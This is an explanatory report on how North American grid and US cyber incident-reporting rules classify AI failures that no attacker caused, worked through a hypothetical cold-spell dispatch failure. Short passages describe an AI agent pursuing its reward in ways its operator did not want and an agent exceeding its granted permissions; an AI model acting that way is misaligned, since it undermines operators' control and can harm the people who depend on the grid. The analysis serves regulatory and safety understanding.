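# How critical infrastructure rules classify AI failures that no attacker caused

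## What a benign AI failure is and why its classification matters

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, communications and finance. The companies and public bodies that run these systems must report certain incidents, some to cybersecurity agencies concerned mainly with attackers and others to safety or reliability regulators concerned mainly with crashes, leaks and blackouts. Operators are now putting AI into their control rooms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, lists uses from forecasting to real-time recommendations for the people balancing supply and demand. When an AI system like this goes wrong and nobody attacked it, it is unclear which authority the operator should tell, if any.

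A benign AI failure is a harmful or wrong action by an AI system that no person intended. "Benign" describes only the cause, and a benign failure can still black out a city. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents* that machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) is fragile enough to cripple the systems around it, including power plants.

### Four ways to fail without an attacker

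An engineer investigating a failure in a conventional control system usually looks for a broken part, such as a stuck relay, or a bug, where a programmer wrote an instruction that does the wrong thing in some circumstance. The engineer can, at least in principle, trace a bug to a line of code and fix it. An AI model can be wrong without any broken part or faulty line of code, because its behaviour comes from its training data. In a technical report on AI and functional safety, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC note that if the data leave out important cases, the resulting model is incorrect (ISO/IEC, 2024).

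The simplest benign AI failure is a wrong output on input unlike the model's training data. Such input does not always cause a failure, and research on weather forecasting shows that the problem is easy to overstate. An early test of three AI weather models found that they underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, with larger errors for larger records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was partly an artefact. Each model gave a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures, which understates the extremes. Even a perfect average will look too low if it is scored only on days that turned out extreme.

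Van Velthoven and colleagues then compared four newer AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes with a leading European physics-based system, using 2022 weather over land, two to ten days ahead. The AI systems scored better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank for the more extreme records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record-breaking heat extremes* (2026) reports a similar result for heat. These weather scores do not carry over to a model that decides which power plants to run, but they do suggest that unfamiliar conditions are a reason to check a model rather than proof that it will fail.

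Model drift is slower. The model was accurate when engineers installed it and loses accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data. Sometimes the inputs change: the season turns, or a technician swaps a sensor for a variant with a different bias voltage. Sometimes the inputs look the same and the right answer changes. Households that replace gas furnaces with electric heat pumps would have this effect on a grid model, because the same temperature would then mean more demand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with partners from six other countries, gives reduced safety and availability as possible results of drift. (Operational technology, or OT, means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.)

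A faulty update suddenly makes a working model worse. Engineers retrain models to keep them accurate, but ISO/IEC observe that continuous retraining moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers rigorously tested. This is a particular risk for infrastructure because common cases dominate the new data, so retraining can make a model worse at handling rare but critical conditions. A grid model that engineers retrain on three mild winters could improve on ordinary days and get worse on a rare day of extreme cold, when its accuracy matters most. Engineers can compare the old and new code of an ordinary software update line by line, but comparing the internal numbers of two versions of a large model reveals much less.

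The remaining form involves AI agents, which take actions instead of only giving advice. An agent can do something its operator did not want while pursuing the goal the operator set. ISO/IEC give the example of a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people. It keeps its sensors on whoever it has found, which earns a high reward, and may miss a critical event elsewhere. Nothing has broken, and in a narrow sense the system is doing what its designers asked. CISA advises caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

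### Safety, security, functional safety and reliability

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems operating correctly, in the words of Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), "in response to their inputs". Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of a heat sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before it overheats. Heat-resistant insulation could protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to anything. Reliability is the ability to keep delivering the service, so a short blackout that hurts nobody is a reliability failure but perhaps not a safety failure.

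Security is harder to pin down, because two definitions are in circulation. One goes by intent: *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) puts unintentional system failures under safety and intentional adversarial actions under security. The other goes by what the event harms. CISA defines security as ensuring properties such as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, and the definition makes no mention of motive. (Roughly: only the right people can read the data, nobody and nothing has corrupted it, and the system is there when people need it.)

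A benign failure can never be a security incident if security is defined by intent, but some qualify if it is defined by properties such as integrity and availability. A faulty update that takes a control-room server down is one example. A model that produces a wrong number is hard to classify even under the second definition, because it can cause a blackout although nobody read, altered or blocked any data and the computers kept running. The wrong output could itself be called a loss of integrity, though that stretches the word.

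Nuclear regulators have worked with safety and security for decades without drawing a clean line between them either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acknowledges in its 2022 glossary that there is "not an exact distinction" between the two. In general, it ties security to intentional acts and safety to harm from radiation "whatever the cause", which makes safety the wider category. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), similarly describes security as safety with the added problem of malicious actors. It says AI products can kill without anyone intending harm, just as a contaminated lettuce leaf can.

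### What a report sets in motion

How an event is classified affects who hears about it and how quickly, who investigates it, and who else learns from it. Security reporting is designed for events caused by an adversary. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a malicious actor exploits a vulnerability, the operator is the victim, and patching makes the next attack harder. Investigators therefore want to know quickly how the attacker got in and who else runs the same software, since the same attacker may already be inside another company. They may also keep their findings confidential for a while, because publishing a little-known vulnerability before operators have patched their systems helps attackers more than defenders.

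Safety and reliability inquiries tend to be slower and more open. Investigators look at design, training, maintenance and procedures, and other operators usually benefit from reading the results.

If a benign AI failure is treated as a cybersecurity incident, investigators may look for an intruder, find none and close the file, and other utilities using the same model may never learn that it performs badly in the cold. Secrecy makes much less sense for a weakness that the weather can trigger than for an unpatched vulnerability. Conversely, if an operator files an attack as a malfunction, the attacker gains time.

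Operators have had trouble knowing which route applies. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, organised with funding from Microsoft. The workshop found well-established channels for sharing cybersecurity information but no equivalent for AI. It was unclear where to share AI safety issues, what counts as an AI incident, and how serious an incident must be before anyone should report it. As one workshop's view from 2024, this is decent evidence that practitioners were confused, but not that the law left a gap, because people can be confused about a rule that covers them.

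### The cause test and the effect threshold

How a reporting rule treats a benign AI failure depends largely on two features, a cause test and an effect threshold. A cause test is a condition on why an event happened, such as that it was malicious or without lawful authority. An effect threshold is the amount of harm or disruption an event must cause before the operator has to report it, which can be measured in megawatts, customers, minutes of outage, injuries or money. If a rule has both, an event must meet both. An all-hazards rule covers accidents, errors, natural events and attacks, so it has no cause test and relies on the threshold to keep the number of reports manageable.

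Small differences in wording matter. A benign failure cannot be "malicious", because that word describes a person's state of mind, but it can be "unauthorised", because an AI agent can exceed its permissions without anyone meaning harm. A cause test can also depend on what the operator suspects rather than on what happened, which makes a large difference in the first hours, when nobody yet knows the cause.

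Only some thresholds cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, either because somebody caught them or by chance. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates AI incidents, in which harm occurs, from AI hazards, in which it could. Its proposed definition of an incident includes a malfunction that disrupts the management or operation of critical infrastructure, whatever caused it, but places no duty on operators.

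### One cold spell in four versions

Suppose a grid operator uses an AI model for dispatch, which means choosing which power plants run and how much power each produces, so that supply matches demand from minute to minute. During an unusual cold spell, the model underestimates how much electricity people will use for heating and leaves too little generation ready.

For Texas in February 2021, *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives a typical winter peak of 57 gigawatts (GW), an extreme case of 67 GW, and an actual peak of 69 GW. These figures show that real weather can push the peak above the case marked "extreme", but not whether an AI model would have done better or worse.

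| Version | What happens | Effect on customers | What the operator knows about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model leaves too little generation ready | 400 megawatts (MW) of load without power for 20 minutes | Model error, no attacker |
| B | A human sees the problem and overrides the model in time | None | Model error, no attacker |
| C | The model drifts for weeks and erodes reserves | None | Nothing until someone checks, then drift |
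| D | The same as in A | The same as in A | For the first day, nobody knows whether it was an attack |

The loss in version A is modest, about 0.6% of that Texas peak. A rule that requires malice does not apply to it. An all-hazards rule applies if its threshold is low enough, so a 300 MW threshold would cover this outage but a 500 MW one would not. The quality of the model does not affect whether either rule applies.

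In Version B, the same model makes the same mistake, and the incident is nearly as informative for anyone trying to prevent the next outage. It does not affect customers, so only a rule that covers near misses would require a report.

In version C, the operator loses reserves, the spare capacity that covers surprises such as a power plant tripping offline. Customers notice nothing unless such a surprise happens. A threshold based on lost load would miss weeks of this, though one based on reserve shortfalls might not. It is also unclear when the incident began, which is a problem if a reporting deadline runs from that moment.

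Version D differs from A only in what people know, and a day of uncertainty is quite plausible. According to ISO/IEC, tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a model produce a very different output without a software malfunction, and hardware failures or ordinary noise may also shift the output. Operators may not be able to tell from the wrong output alone which of these happened. CISA warns that models that are hard to explain are also hard to diagnose, and tells operators to prepare response plans for both malicious activity and AI system failure. But a response plan does not settle whom to notify on the first day, so *When it comes to AI incidents* calls for clear escalation paths from a safety incident to a security incident.

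### What each kind of evidence can show

The text of a rule is the best evidence of whether version A, B, C or D triggers a duty. It doesn't show what operators actually report, since they may misread the rule, miss the event or decide that it falls just under the threshold. It also leaves open how a regulator will read a word like "integrity" when the only thing that went wrong was the model. Whether a rule mentions AI is weak evidence of whether it covers AI failures, because a rule that counts lost megawatts covers an AI failure without naming it. A text may also not be binding. Parts of CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology read like a list of duties, but its disclaimer makes every action in it voluntary.

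Engineering standards show how specialists define a failure and what they expect designers to do about it, which may differ from what the law requires. Incident statistics can show how often operators report malfunctions compared with attacks, but they depend on the categories on the reporting form. If the form has no category for AI errors, the statistics will show none even if some occurred. A case report can trace one failure in detail from cause to consequence, but it cannot show how common such failures are.

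Expert reviews can compare industries and find problems that no single operator would notice, but their findings depend on whom the reviewers asked and what they chose to leave out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries and excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* concentrates on security incidents. Both scopes are reasonable, but an operator in version D would not know on the first day which paper to consult.

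## Two reporting tracks for the North American power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, writes both the security and the reliability reporting rules for the North American grid. Its standards are mandatory for the high-voltage network, which NERC calls the bulk electric system (BES). The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews these standards and can enforce them alongside NERC. Ayoub (2026), who directs FERC's Office of Electric Reliability, told a Senate subcommittee that the office takes the lead on both the reliability and the security of the grid. Most Canadian provinces also apply NERC standards, under their own laws.

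An AI failure on the grid that no attacker caused therefore falls under a regulator, but the operator does not necessarily have to report it. Under CIP-008, NERC's standard for security incidents, whether an incident is reportable depends on its cause. Under EOP-004, its standard for reporting grid events, the test is mostly whether the effects reach set thresholds.

### What the security standard covers

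According to NERC's *Cyber Security* (2019), a draft guide to CIP-008-6, the sixth version of the standard, only "a malicious act or suspicious event" can be a Cyber Security Incident, and it must have one of two effects. Either it disrupts a BES Cyber System, or it breaches the protection around one with a high or medium impact rating, meaning the electronic perimeter, the physical perimeter, or the equipment that controls and monitors electronic access. Failed attempts at either also count. A BES Cyber System is a group of computers that performs a task the grid's reliability depends on.

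The operator must report only some of these incidents. It must report any that compromised or disrupted a BES Cyber System performing a reliability task, or the electronic perimeter or access controls of a high or medium impact system. It must also report attempts to compromise high or medium impact systems or their access controls, and it writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt.

In *Cyber Security Incidents*, Georgoulis explains for companies in Texas that reports go to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which shares warnings across the industry. After determining that an event is reportable, the operator has one hour to report an incident, or until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt. It can send the first notice before it knows the details, but it must eventually report the incident's functional impact, the attack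 vector and the level of intrusion. If a model misjudged the weather, the operator would have no attack vector or level of intrusion to report.

The duty to report attempts dates from FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (Order No. 848, 2018). Operators had reported no incidents in 2015 and 2016 under the previous version of CIP-008, and FERC suspected that real threats were going unreported because of the threshold. FERC endorsed a NERC recommendation to include "zero-consequence incidents that might be precursors to something more serious". In 2023, FERC staff still recommended in their annual audit report that operators report all cyber security incidents and attempts.

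The reasoning behind Order 848 is a good argument for reporting near misses in general, but FERC applied it only to security. The order lowered the level of harm that makes an incident reportable but did not change which causes count. It now requires operators to report a failed intrusion that did no harm, but not a harmless model error, even if the error is just as likely to precede something worse.

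### Can an unexplained malfunction be "suspicious"?

A benign failure cannot be malicious, but it can be "suspicious" for a while, because that word describes how an event looks to the people investigating it. NERC's guide is the best available evidence of how broadly the word applies, though it only offers examples and lets operators use other methods.

The guide includes a sample severity scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 is background activity, such as random scans from the internet. Level 1 covers events that needed investigation but turned out to be neither malicious nor suspicious, and these are not Cyber Security Incidents. One of NERC's benign examples is a backhoe driver who loses control and crashes into a control house. The crash breaches the physical perimeter, but the operator establishes that it was an accident and that the cybersecurity controls are still in place.

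Another example is closer to an AI failure. Someone changes the password on an account that software uses, but nobody updates the software. It keeps trying the old password until the system locks the account. The operator's own software caused the lockout without an attacker, and NERC classes the event as benign once the operator confirms this explanation.

In another of the guide's examples, however, an operator's own monitoring tool can cause a reportable incident. The tool normally scans the operator's systems on a schedule. If it scans at an unexpected time and the operator judges this suspicious, that is a Cyber Security Incident. If it keeps scanning and targets particular ports, that is an attempt to compromise. If it gains unauthorised access, the incident is reportable. Events caused by the operator's own software are therefore not exempt, and an AI agent that exceeded its permissions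 could be classified in the same way. NERC does not explain how to classify the event if the operator then learns that no person was behind the scans. Judging by the backhoe and password examples, it would probably be reclassified as benign.

NERC's sample criteria for an attempt are harder to apply to an AI agent. The sample definition requires "malicious intent", but its examples include an authorised user who tries to gain privileges beyond those granted. An AI agent could do that without malicious intent. An operator could specify in its own criteria whether such a case counts as an attempt.

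Under several of the sample criteria, an event counts as an attempt if the operator has investigated and could not rule out a suspicious source. But the signs on NERC's list, such as logins at odd hours, repeated failed logins and malicious code, concern access and communications. The list does not include bad forecasts.

On this evidence, an unexplained AI malfunction can count as a suspicious event if it looks like an intrusion, such as when an agent opens connections it has never used before. A malfunction that looks like a poor prediction probably does not count. This distinction is awkward because an attacker who subtly altered a model's inputs would also produce something that looks like a poor prediction.

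### Which AI tools count as BES Cyber Systems

The part of the definition about disruption applies only to BES Cyber Systems, and an AI tool may not be one. Under NERC's glossary, a device qualifies if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes of when the device was needed.

NERC's security rules would probably cover a dispatch tool that sends instructions to power plants every few minutes. They probably would not cover a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand, because people have hours to notice a mistake. Tools that only advise a human are harder to classify, since their output does no harm until someone acts on it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post from a consultancy that works on these standards, acknowledges that some AI tools will fall outside the rules and still carry operational risk.

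If a forecasting tool is not a BES Cyber System, even a deliberate attack on it may not count as a Cyber Security Incident unless the attack also reaches a system that qualifies. A dispatch tool can be a BES Cyber System because its malfunction would hurt the grid within minutes. But the cause test comes first, so a benign error in that tool is not an incident, and CIP-008 does not require a report when it malfunctions without any sign of an attacker.

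### Megawatts and minutes

FERC's *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018) approved the fourth version of EOP-004, the event-reporting standard, along with standards on restarting the grid after a blackout and on losing a control centre. US operators can report on both tracks with DOE-417 (formerly OE-417), a form they must also file with the Department of Energy. According to the department's *DOE417 Form Instructions*, 14 of the form's 27 criteria satisfy EOP-004 and two others satisfy CIP-008, provided the operator ticks the boxes for sharing the form with the right bodies.

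The thresholds below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, in the version approved until May 2027. "Firm" load is demand from customers the utility has committed to supply without interruption, unlike customers who have agreed to be cut off when power is short.

| Event | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled loss of firm load | 300 MW for 15 minutes | 1 hour |
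| The same, at a utility whose peak last year was 3,000 MW or less | 200 MW for 15 minutes | 24 hours or end of next business day, whichever is later |
| Deliberate shedding of firm load under an emergency policy | 100 MW, for any length of time | 1 hour |
| Loss of service to customers | More than 50,000 for 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Loss of generation within one minute | 2,000 MW in the eastern or western grid, 1,400 MW in Texas | 24 hours or end of next business day, whichever is later |
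| Voltage deviation during a grid emergency | 10% for 15 minutes | 24 hours or end of next business day, whichever is later |
| Complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre | 30 minutes | 24 hours or end of next business day, whichever is later |

None of these criteria depends on what caused the incident. An operator that loses 300 MW for 15 minutes has to report it whether the cause was an ice storm, a hacker or a bad model. The form's criteria for physical attacks, damage from intentional human action, and physical threats other than weather do depend on cause.

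The criterion for loss of monitoring or control also applies whatever the cause, but it covers only a "complete" loss. An operator would have to report a faulty AI update that blanked every screen in a control room for half an hour. The criterion would not apply if an AI tool fed those screens plausible but wrong numbers for a week, because monitoring and control would still be working in the ordinary sense. Partial failures can be serious, as when an alarm system failed silently before the 2003 blackout.

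Two other criteria apply to any "cyber event" that interrupts electrical operations and any that "could potentially impact" the adequacy or reliability of the power system. The second requires no outage, so it would work well for near misses and drift if "cyber event" included malfunctions.

The instructions are ambiguous about whether a cyber event requires an attacker. In explaining the form's list of causes, the U.S. Department of Energy first describes a cyber event as one on or through a computer network that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the electrical system. That would cover some failures that no attacker caused, but the department then calls such an event "a cyber-attack". An operator could defend the broad reading, but the narrow one fits the instructions better, and an operator who took it would have no reason to file.

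Another problem is that the form's list of causes lets an operator report an AI failure without identifying it as one. The options include weather, equipment failure, fuel shortages, operator actions, cyber events, "unknown" and "other", but there is no option for a software or automation fault. An operator whose model failed in a cold spell might reasonably tick "weather". The American Public Power Association notes that the latest revision added sub-categories for the causes of certain incidents. On the current form, these fall under physical attack, suspicious activity and cyber event, so they add no detail about malfunctions.

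The form does have a narrative section, where the operator describes the event and, "as appropriate", its cause. The final version is due within 72 hours, which may be too soon to diagnose a model that is hard to explain. The department can also withhold the narrative from the public where a freedom-of-information exemption applies. Other utilities that use the same model may therefore learn little from it.

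### Misoperation reviews and voluntary analysis

PRC-004 is the NERC standard that comes closest to requiring operators to investigate malfunctions regardless of cause or consequence. It covers misoperations, in which a protection system acts when it should not or fails to act when it should. After a circuit breaker operates, its owner has 120 days to determine whether the protection system misoperated. After finding a cause, the owner generally has 60 days to write a plan to correct it. These requirements apply even if nobody loses power, and whether the cause was a wrong setting, a worn part or a design mistake. NERC uses this reporting to calculate misoperation rates.

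PRC-004 does not cover AI dispatch and forecasting tools. It applies to protection systems, which NERC's glossary defines as relays that respond to electrical quantities such as current, plus the sensors, communications, power supply and circuits they need. A manufacturer could put a machine-learning model inside a relay, and PRC-004 would then presumably cover the model's mistakes. If a dispatch model wrongly leaves a power plant switched off, the mistake is similar and its effects may be larger, but PRC-004 does not require the model's owner to investigate.

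NERC and its regional bodies also run an event analysis programme, in which engineers study disturbances and share what they learn. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting* encourages companies in its region to take part after a disturbance, and a ReliabilityFirst staff member contacts whoever submitted the report. The programme is probably the best existing place for a detailed account of an AI failure, since its purpose is to understand what went wrong. But participation is voluntary, and analysis usually starts with an event large enough to notice.

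### The four versions on both tracks

The four versions of the cold spell are classified as follows, assuming the operator is in the United States, the lost load is firm, and the AI tool is a BES Cyber System. If the tool is not a BES Cyber System, a CIP-008 report is even less likely.

| Version | Security report under CIP-008 | Reliability report on DOE-417 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 400 MW lost for 20 minutes, known model error | No | Yes, within 1 hour |
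| B: human overrides the model in time | No | No, unless the rescue itself meets a criterion |
| C: weeks of drift erode reserves | No | No |
| D: same outage as A, cause unknown | Only if the operator judges it suspicious | Yes, within 1 hour |

In version A, the operator knows that the model was wrong and that nobody interfered with it. The event is neither malicious nor suspicious, so the security track requires nothing further. On the reliability track, the outage exceeds the threshold of 300 MW for 15 minutes if the loss was uncontrolled. But when generation is short, operators often disconnect some customers deliberately to keep the grid from collapsing, or relays do it automatically when the grid's frequency falls. The form classifies both as load shedding, which has a threshold of only 100 MW. A large utility would therefore have to report a 250 MW outage if it shed the load on purpose,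 but not under these load criteria if the loss was uncontrolled.

In Version B, whether the same model error must be reported can depend on how the human responds. If the human ignores the model and starts another power plant, no criterion applies. If the human has to ask the public to use less electricity, or lowers the voltage across the system by 3%, the operator must send the Department of Energy a report within an hour.

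Version C does not have to be reported because none of the 27 criteria measures reserves. This is probably the clearest gap in the grid's reporting rules. The form covers potential effects on the adequacy of supply only when they come from cyber events, physical attacks or fuel emergencies. Other NERC standards require operators to hold reserves, so an operator that discovers the drift may also have violated one of those. But dealing with a compliance problem is different from reporting an incident, and it would not necessarily reveal that a model was responsible.

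In version D the operator has to file the reliability report within an hour, as in version A, and can tick "unknown" as the cause. The main strength of a rule without a cause test is that it puts the outage on record before anyone has explained it. The security report depends on the operator's judgement. If the operator finds the event suspicious and determines that it disrupted the dispatch system, it has one hour from that determination to tell E-ISAC and CISA. It can use the same form or file separately, and it can send an update if the cause turns out to be drift.

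If the operator sees nothing suspicious on the first day, it owes no security report yet. If it finds evidence of an attack a week later, the one-hour reporting period under CIP-008 begins then. In the meantime, the Department of Energy would know about the outage, but CISA might not, because the operator chooses whether to share the form with CISA. CIRCIA, a separate US law on cyber reporting, raises a similar problem because it depends on an unlawful act.

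### When the model changes and the baseline does not

A faulty update is harder to trace if nobody knows it was installed. NERC's standard for managing changes, CIP-010, is meant to prevent this. For each system the standard covers, the operator records a baseline of the operating system or firmware, the installed software and its version, the open network ports and the security patches. For the most critical systems, the operator then checks for changes at least once every 35 days and investigates any unauthorised ones.

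This works well for conventional software, where a change in behaviour normally comes with a change in one of the recorded items. Ampyx Cyber points out that a vendor can update an AI model without changing any of them. Suppose a utility's control-room software sends data to a model on the vendor's servers and displays the answer. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the recommendations on the screen can change while the utility's computer keeps the same operating system, program, ports and patches. Something similar could happen with a model on the utility's own machine, if the new version arrives as a data file and the program keeps its version number.

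This also affects incident reporting. NERC's guide lists the 35-day baseline check as one source operators can use to set their criteria for an attempted compromise, so an unexplained baseline change may start a security investigation. This check would not flag a model update that leaves the baseline unchanged, whether the vendor made an honest mistake or someone tampered with the model.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* proposes that utilities treat a new model version as a change in its own right. They would record the model's identifier and version date, keep the release notes and test results, and decide whether to roll back. It also suggests asking whether an update expands what a tool can monitor, recommend or do. This depends on vendors telling their customers when a model changes. The argument is based more on the text of the standards than on experience, because the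 recent AI incidents that Ampyx Cyber cites in its September post all happened outside the utility sector.

### Access to AI tools in FERC's 2026 audits

FERC staff published lessons from their 2026 security audits on October 13, 2026, and AI was one of the three subjects. According to Ampyx Cyber's summary, *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the staff found that AI tools are increasingly common inside the networks that NERC's security standards cover, and that utilities generally keep the tools under control but differ in how they handle the tools' access. FERC calls them "super intelligence" tools and gives ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. The staff tied the finding to the parts of the CIP-004 standard on granting and revoking access to critical systems and to sensitive information about them.

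This is evidence that AI has reached these networks, and an AI tool with access to a critical system has more ways to fail badly. It is weaker evidence about how often anything goes wrong, because the audits were confidential and covered only several companies, and the finding concerns what the tools can access rather than whether their output is correct. Ampyx Cyber notes that the report doesn't create any new standard.

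Another lesson from the audit may matter as much for AI, although FERC did not connect the two. In some cases an affiliate or contractor controlled power plants for several companies from one place. Each company rated its own systems as low impact, but the combined operation was large enough to count as medium impact. A shared AI tool could create the same situation. If one vendor's model dispatched plants for ten small generators, each company might consider it a minor piece of software, yet a single bad update could affect all ten. The rating also affects reporting, because companies must report attempted compromises only for high and medium impact systems.

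State regulators have started with the more basic task of finding out where utilities use AI. New York ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to list every AI use in their operations by November 16, 2026, and to disclose how they govern it, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the increasing use of these systems. New York could use an inventory to identify which utilities rely on a dispatch model. But it would learn that a model had been drifting for weeks, as in version C, only if the utility noticed and reported it.

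## US cyber reporting that depends on an unlawful act

NERC's standards apply only to the power grid. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in March 2022, will require companies in 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the White House was still reviewing that rule in November 2026. Until the final rule is published, the best evidence of how the duty will work is the statute and CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024).

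The proposal covers every company in those sectors that is larger than a small business, and smaller companies that meet a criterion for their sector. An electricity company meets the criterion if it has to report under NERC's security standards or file the Department of Energy's incident form. CIRCIA would therefore cover the grid operator in the cold-spell example. Whether the operator would have to report its model's error depends mainly on whether anyone acted without lawful authority.

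### A cause test and four impacts

For CIRCIA, Congress took its definition of a cyber incident from an older homeland security law. The definition covers an occurrence that jeopardises an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it, "without lawful authority". Because of that phrase, whether an event qualifies depends partly on its cause. The term "information system" includes operational technology, so it covers computers that dispatch power plants as well as those that send invoices.

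A cyber incident becomes reportable if it leads to at least one of four impacts:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations, or deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, or through a compromised supply chain

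Congress set these impacts as a minimum, so CISA's rule can require more serious impacts but not less serious ones. None of them has a numeric threshold, unlike the 300 MW on the Department of Energy's form, and CISA expects companies to judge each case on its facts. A public website going down for a few minutes would usually not be serious enough. An incident that disrupts a BES Cyber System performing a reliability task probably would be.

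The 400 MW outage in version A probably has the third impact, because the utility failed to deliver electricity. The first impact is more doubtful. CISA takes its definition of integrity from the US standards institute NIST, which defines it as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and a bad forecast does not fit that definition.

### What "regardless of cause" means

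The proposed definition also includes "any cyber incident regardless of cause". An event must involve an unlawful act to count as a cyber incident, so this phrase does not make CIRCIA an all-hazards rule.

The causes CISA lists after the phrase are a compromised service provider, a compromised supply chain, a denial-of-service attack (which floods a system with traffic), a ransomware attack, and the exploitation of a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about). All of these are ways for an attacker to get in or do damage. CISA wanted to avoid a "blind spot" in which a company escapes reporting because of how the incident started, for example through a supplier. The phrase widens the methods and routes that count but keeps the cause test. CISA confirms this elsewhere in the proposal, where it says that a company that knows the cause with certainty has to report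 only if someone perpetrated the incident without lawful authority.

This condition is easy to miss in short summaries of the rule. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) write in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that any incident meeting one of the four impact criteria would trigger reporting. This is correct if "incident" has its legal meaning, but an engineer whose model has failed might not read it that way.

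### When the operator does not know the cause

The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. Some commenters wanted the period to start only once a company had confirmed the incident. CISA disagreed, calling reasonable belief "a much lower threshold". It wants reports early enough to warn other companies before the same attacker reaches them. A company may first do a preliminary analysis, such as ruling out benign causes, but CISA expects this to take hours rather than days.

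That timetable suits ransomware, where victims learn what happened from the ransom note. Ruling out an attack is harder when an AI model fails. Engineers may have to rerun the model on the day's data, compare it with the previous version and check whether anyone tampered with its inputs, and they are unlikely to finish in an afternoon.

The proposal also describes the required belief in two ways. In one sentence, the company must reasonably believe that the impacts resulted from activity without lawful authority. A few lines later, it need only believe that the incident "may have been perpetrated" that way. An engineer who thinks the model probably drifted but can't rule out tampering would not hold the first belief but might well hold the second. CISA presents the weaker version as its conclusion, so a cautious operator would probably follow it.

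Even the weaker version requires some grounds for suspicion. If the access logs look normal and the cold was far outside the model's training data, an operator could reasonably believe, without being certain, that nobody interfered. CISA gives little guidance on cases between suspicion and certainty, which would probably include many AI failures in their first few days.

### The same outage on day one and day three

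Suppose the outage in version D happens on a Monday morning. By the afternoon, engineers have found an unexplained shift in the model's inputs and reasonably believe that someone may have tampered with them. The operator now has until Thursday afternoon to report. On Wednesday, the engineers establish with certainty that the shift came from a technician lawfully replacing a sensor. If the operator has not yet filed a report, it no longer has to under CISA's wording.

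If the operator filed on Tuesday, CISA has a record of the outage. The operator must then "promptly" correct any material error in the report. Finding that there was no attacker would presumably require a correction, although most of CISA's examples of material corrections concern attackers' methods and identities. An operator that expects to find a benign cause therefore has a reason to wait most of the 72 hours before filing, even though CISA wants early reports.

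CISA would learn of some AI failures that no attacker caused through CIRCIA reports, but mainly from operators that reported quickly or took a long time to diagnose the problem. A count of the AI malfunctions in these reports would therefore be a poor measure of how often models fail.

### Near misses and eroded reserves

CIRCIA does not cover near misses, even if an attacker caused them. The older law covers events that "actually or imminently" jeopardise a system, but Congress left imminent danger out of CIRCIA and required one of the listed impacts to occur. The Department of Homeland Security's proposed model definition for federal agencies included incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" harm, but CISA omitted that part because it thought the statute did not allow it. An intrusion that a firewall stops therefore does not have to be reported under CIRCIA, though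 NERC's standard may require a grid operator to report it as an attempt.

The second impact, on safety and resiliency, can occur before any physical harm does. One of CISA's examples is a cyber incident that significantly increases the potential for a release of hazardous material, whether or not any escapes. CISA also quotes NIST's definition of resilience, which includes the ability to "withstand and recover rapidly from disruption". Reserves give a grid that ability, so an operator might well have to report an intruder who secretly eroded its reserves for weeks, even if no customer lost power.

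The drifting model in version C does the same damage, so it could meet CIRCIA's effect threshold even though the Department of Energy's form does not cover it. The cause test still excludes it because nobody acted unlawfully.

| Version | Does it have a listed impact? | Report to CISA under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: 400 MW lost for 20 minutes, known model error | Probably | No |
| B: human overrides the model in time | No | No |
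| C: weeks of drift erode reserves | Possibly, on resiliency | No, once the operator knows it was drift |
| D on day one: same outage as A, cause unknown | Probably | Yes, if the operator reasonably believes that someone may have acted unlawfully |
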